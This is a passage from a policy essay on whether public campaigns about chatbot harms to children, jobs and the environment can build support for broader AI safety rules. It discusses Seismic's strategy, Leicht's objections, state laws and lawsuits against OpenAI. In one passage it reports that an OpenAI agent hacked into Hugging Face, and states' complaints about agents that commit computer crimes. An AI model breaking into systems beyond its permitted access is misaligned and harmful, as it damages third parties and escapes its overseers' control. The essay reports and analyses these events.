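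Some evidence suggests that the blunt version can persuade people who sit down to listen. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The share who thought the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent, a difference of only two or three people. Soares co-wrote the book, the audience had chosen to come, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted. The result counts against the idea that people automatically dismiss such a message, but it is weak evidence about people who would never attend.

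Talking about extinction does not seem to distract people from everyday harms either. In experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate problems.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. This poses a problem for Seismic's second premise, because the warning was about extinction and included no story about children or jobs.

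Seismic could reply that attention also rose in May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned about AI, but no mass movement followed. It could add that a named person giving up a job is the kind of concrete story it recommends. Both replies are reasonable, and the second suggests that the messenger may matter as much as the subject. But Seismic's message test and the British trial both took place before Coxon resigned, so neither shows how the public would respond to an extinction warning now.

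## Whether public campaigns produce useful rules or backfire

Seismic's fourth premise is that raising AI's salience would lead to more than safer chatbots for teenagers, which alone would do little about catastrophic risk. The record up to late 2026 is mixed. Anger over chatbots has led to many laws, most of them narrow, and to some lawsuits in which plaintiffs seek something broader.

### How a rule for one harm might reach another

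Trippenbach and colleagues base their idea of policy demand on research into "issue bundling", in which separate but related worries add up, and use environmental policy as their example. The American Clean Air Act of 1970, which they do not discuss, shows how a law can come to cover more than its original purpose. Congress wrote it mainly to deal with smog and other local pollution. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that it also covered greenhouse gases, because it defined air pollutants so broadly. This example is encouraging for Seismic, although the ruling came 37 years after the law passed.

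The scope of an AI law matters just as much. Suppose a state requires companies to test how chatbots respond to a suicidal 15-year-old before releasing them. The regulator will need early access to each model, staff who can test it, and the power to delay its release. The same access and power would help it check whether a model can assist with a biological weapon, although it would have to hire different experts. But if the law covers only chatbots that act like companions, the regulator has no authority over an AI agent that writes software. And if the law requires testing only before public release, a company can avoid testing its most dangerous model by using it only internally.

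### What the chatbot suicides led to

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Around the same time, 44 state attorneys general demanded that AI companies protect young users, according to eWEEK's *US State Officials Issue AI Giants Ultimatum over Teen Deaths*. Attorneys general are their states' chief lawyers, and most are elected, so they have reason to notice what upsets voters.

In November 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) and the Social Media Victims Law Center announced seven more suits, which alleged that OpenAI had rushed out GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, without proper testing. In a later letter, described in ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*, 42 attorneys general cited suicides and asked the main developers for child protection and more rigorous testing. This is evidence for spillover, because people angry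 about teenagers' deaths were asking for two of the general measures on Seismic's list, testing and liability.

Legislatures mostly chose narrower measures. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states in 2026. By September, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws commonly require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI, protect minors and respond properly to users in crisis. They also bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. Most apply only to chatbots with humanlike traits, and this kind of definition prevents spillover.

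The two kinds of law can be quite separate, as they were in California. In autumn 2025 the governor signed SB 53, which makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans and protects whistleblowers, and about two weeks later he signed a companion chatbot law. SB 53 is much closer to what Seismic wants, but it grew out of SB 1047, a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024. AI safety advocates had been working on SB 1047 well before the Raine case, so the suicides cannot explain where SB 53 came from, though they may have made it easier for the governor to sign.

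The two concerns raised in the paper, shallow fixes and organised opposition, were both reasonable. The industry did organise through its super PACs. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies have also tried to write state chatbot rules that exempt some of their key products. This may be harder for campaigners to counter than open opposition, because a legislator can vote for the company's bill and still tell parents that the state has acted.

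The lawsuits of October 2026 went further than the laws. Eight states sued OpenAI on the same day, mainly alleging that it had falsely claimed its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints cover suicide, violence, medical advice, children's data and AI agents that commit computer crimes. Iowa added a count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and was reviewing misaligned models.

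Texas sued nine days later. Its complaint opens with a 2015 remark attributed to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Texas asks the court to make OpenAI block minors from its product and get approval for any new model from a court-appointed outside evaluator. The suit comes closer than anything else in the case to the result Seismic predicts, because it combines a narrow fix for children with a general check on new models.

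However, Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, reports that Paxton, the attorney general who filed the suit, was running for the US Senate with money from Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI. Texas had taken no action against Musk over sexual deepfakes made with his chatbot, Grok. Public anger may have made the suit attractive, but a donor's interests may have done so too.

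| Measure | Position in late 2026 | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, crisis protocols and safeguards for minors | Twelve states had passed laws by September | Narrow |
| Wider limits on how chatbots behave with children | New York enacted them in October | Narrow |
| Blocking minors from ChatGPT | Texas is asking a court to order it | Narrow |
| Penalties for unfounded claims of safety | Eight states are suing under existing law | General |
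| Outside approval of new models | Texas is asking a court to order it | General |

The general measures in the table are still only requests, and they may have another cause. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Iowa and 14 other states demanded answers within weeks, as 1430 KASI's *Iowa, 14 Other States Asking for Transparency, Accountability, From Open AI* (2026) reported. The October suits also cite the hack. The states may therefore have asked about dangerous agents because of the hack, and perhaps would have done so even if no teenager had died.

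Public anger about harm to children still seems to have helped. The states already had a method for suing technology companies over harm to teenagers, and had used it to win an $18 billion settlement from Meta in August 2026. They could add the hack to the same kind of complaint. But the child-safety measures Meta agreed to applied to Facebook and Instagram and did not bind its competitors. If OpenAI settles on similar terms, the claims about agents could be dropped in the negotiations.

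### What happens to demand after a law passes

Trippenbach and colleagues cite the political scientist Christopher Wlezien when they argue that policy responds to public opinion. His best-known work, a 1995 article on American attitudes to government spending, is also about how opinion responds to policy. He compared the public to a thermostat, which signals for heat when a room is cold and stops once it is warm. In his data, support for more spending tended to fall after spending rose.

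The model is R = P* − P, where P* is the amount of policy people want, P is the amount they have, and R is their demand for more. If voters want AI regulation at 60 on a scale of 100 and have 20, their demand is 40. A chatbot law that raises the level to 45 cuts demand to 15, even though nobody is any less worried about AI. If the law does nothing about catastrophic risk, campaigners have used up most of the demand without getting what they wanted.

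Issue bundling makes this worse, because people who see AI as one subject may accept a law about chatbots as action on AI in general. If they see chatbots and dangerous agents as separate subjects, the chatbot law won't reduce demand for other rules, but anger about chatbots is also less likely to help pass those rules. Seismic therefore needs people's anger about chatbots to extend to dangerous agents, without a chatbot law convincing them that the government has done enough about both.

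The paper's remedy is to keep pressing after the first law passes. This might work, particularly if AI keeps causing new problems and so raises P*. Early signs from the states are fairly good for Seismic. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska had passed companion chatbot laws before they sued OpenAI in October. New York already had such a law when it adopted restrictions that ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) calls farther-reaching.

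But officials made these decisions, and Wlezien's model is about voters. The laws in Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska do not take effect until 2027, so few people there can have noticed a change yet. A better test would be to ask the same voters about AI regulation before and after the laws take effect.

### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that organised efforts to create a popular movement for AI safety would probably do more harm than good. Leicht wants some of the same rules as Seismic. He criticised groups like Pause AI and the publicity campaign for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but much of his reasoning applies to any public campaign on AI.

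Leicht first argues that useful policy requests keep changing. A movement formed a few years ago might have demanded a pause at the level of GPT-4, or special rules for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. He considers both unworkable by 2025, because developers had found other ways to improve their models and Chinese competitors had caught up. A small group of experts can drop an outdated request in a week, but members of a mass movement may see the change as a betrayal. He compares such a movement to the Brexit campaign, which united people with very different motives around one demand and could not easily move them on to another.

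Much of the Brexit coalition later regrouped around migration under the same leader, Nigel Farage, so movements can evidently change their demands, though perhaps not in the direction an expert would choose. Seismic's list is also less likely to become outdated than a numerical threshold, because audits and liability would make sense however companies train their models. Leicht would answer that such measures are too dull to rally anyone, which is presumably why Seismic wants to rally people around children instead. But the public would then be angry about something other than what campaigners want to change, and a politician could please the public with a law that does nothing for safety.

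Some critics within the AI safety field see the opposite fault in existing campaigns, which often make no political request. The video channel AI in Context has millions of views but mostly steers its audience towards a newsletter. The organisers of one training scheme for influencers measured their success in views per dollar. Seismic does better because its paper names the measures it wants, but its message test asked people only whether they would act, not what they would support. A campaign that tells people to ring their representative about a specific bill would answer these critics and reduce the gap that worries Leicht.

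He also objects that campaigners can't tell whether they are reducing the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, and can move from seat belts to speed limits while keeping the same goal. Extinction risk can't be counted this way, and some apparent victories may make things worse, such as when a company withholds a powerful model from the public but uses it internally. Campaigning on everyday harms partly solves this, because people can see whether fewer teenagers come to harm. But that number could improve while the risk of catastrophe grows, and the movement might then stop because it believes it has succeeded.

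Leicht's warning about capture is the most serious for Seismic. A campaign that draws on anger about jobs, inequality or the environment may end up serving only those causes, especially since he expects the 2028 elections to be fairly populist. Trippenbach and colleagues cite him approvingly when they reject a movement devoted narrowly to AI safety. Their approach avoids the difficulty he sees in selling complicated arguments about extinction, but it is even more exposed to capture because their supporters would never have joined for the sake of safety. Environmental damage was the most motivating harm in the British trial, so such a campaign could easily become a movement against data centres, which might slow AI down a little or only cause the data centres to be built elsewhere.

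*The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, collects several replies. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI, and that the organised groups that turn up will decide what the law contains. He thinks staying out of mass politics guarantees that safety is left out. John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, is mainly worried about extinction but thinks campaigners must "take side roads" through concerns about children and data centres. McCoy argues that those concerns share a cause, the unaccountable power of a few AI companies.

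McCoy is probably right that a weak place in a coalition is better than none. His argument gives safety advocates a reason to join, but it doesn't show that their partners will work for audits of the most powerful models, since partners who distrust billionaires might be satisfied with taxing them.

### Sponsored support and radical allies

Leicht also fears that paid organising will discredit support that already exists. Politicians treat 5,000 angry callers as a sign of what many more voters think. If they learn that a wealthy foundation recruited the callers, they may ignore them, along with people who called on their own. He thinks the campaign against the 2025 moratorium succeeded because senators believed the opposition was genuine. In his account, officials in the Trump administration were already watching who funded AI safety groups and dismissing advice they could trace to the main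 donors.

The accusation has since become common. Transformer reports that the investor Marc Andreessen has called efforts to communicate AI risks "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money". Leicht does not object to ordinary people getting involved, only to sponsors who build the movement for them. Pointing out that people like Sherman came to the subject from outside and need no one to invent their fears therefore does not fully answer the objection. Seismic is vulnerable to it because it has published a plan to raise everyday worries for the sake of catastrophic ones, and the paper names no funder. Disclosing its donors would be an easy way to weaken the charge.

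The remaining objection is that extreme allies may damage the reputation of experts. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about extinction risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages in Pause AI's public chat group. Pause AI condemned the attack. Sherman had earlier lost his job at the Center for AI Safety, about two weeks after it hired him, when recordings emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language. Defenders of public campaigning reply that decades of climate activism have led to little violence against oil executives, and that organised politics gives angry people an alternative to violence.

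Research on other movements is more favourable to radicals than Leicht's warning suggests. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments in 2022 with 2,772 people, on animal rights and climate change. Participants who read about a radical group became more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced this effect, but radical goals did not. A later British study by researchers including members of Social Change Lab examined a week of road blockades by the climate group Just Stop Oil. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation.

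Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if the public can tell them apart. This is a fair reading of the experiments, which presented the two groups as separate. Friends of the Earth had been well known for decades before Just Stop Oil existed, whereas few people could name a moderate AI safety group. Safety organisations often share donors, which makes it easy for opponents to link them. The studies measured public support, but an association with radicals that voters never notice may still hurt an expert who advises a minister. Wasow's finding that violent protest helped the Republicans in 1968 is another reason for caution, because a movement can lose an election even if support for its moderates grows.

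Seismic campaigns about homework and jobs, which gives it some distance from the radicals who protest against superintelligence. But its name appears beside Pause AI's on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, so a hostile journalist could easily link the two groups.

### Narrow groups and wide coalitions

Leicht instead proposes a range of small organisations, each speaking for a particular group or issue. His model is Encode, which presents itself as a voice for young people and has worked on laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Unions could similarly speak for workers, and artists could speak on copyright. Such groups are harder to capture because they have no wider platform to take over, and one group's mistakes do less damage to safety experts.

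This resembles Seismic's own advice to find receptive audiences and speak to them about what they already fear. But a union that campaigns on AI and jobs is pursuing its members' interests and can say so openly, while Seismic would be encouraging workers to demand something partly for another purpose. Seismic could avoid this problem by supplying research and advertising skills to existing groups, which is close to how it describes itself.

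The coalitions that formed in 2026 try to combine narrow groups without merging them. Each signatory of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* keeps its own cause, so there is no single movement to take over. Because the signatories include both unions and conservative religious groups, a politician cannot easily dismiss them all as belonging to one party. But a text acceptable to all of them may be too general to settle what a bill should contain.

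The Pro-Human AI Coalition is more organised, with more than 50 member organisations. Its plans include coordinating state, federal and international policy and running campaigns on "messaging proven to move people from concern to action", which is almost exactly Seismic's speciality. Its steering committee consists of the AI research institute Mila, the Future of Life Institute, the Omidyar Network, Project Liberty and Ergo Impact. None of these is a union or a church, so the coalition can more easily answer the complaint that campaigns lack policy expertise than the complaint that they lack genuine popular support. A much smaller coalition in Pittsburgh has instead recruited two unions with about 1,000 members each, and it wants a treaty on AI between the United States and China.
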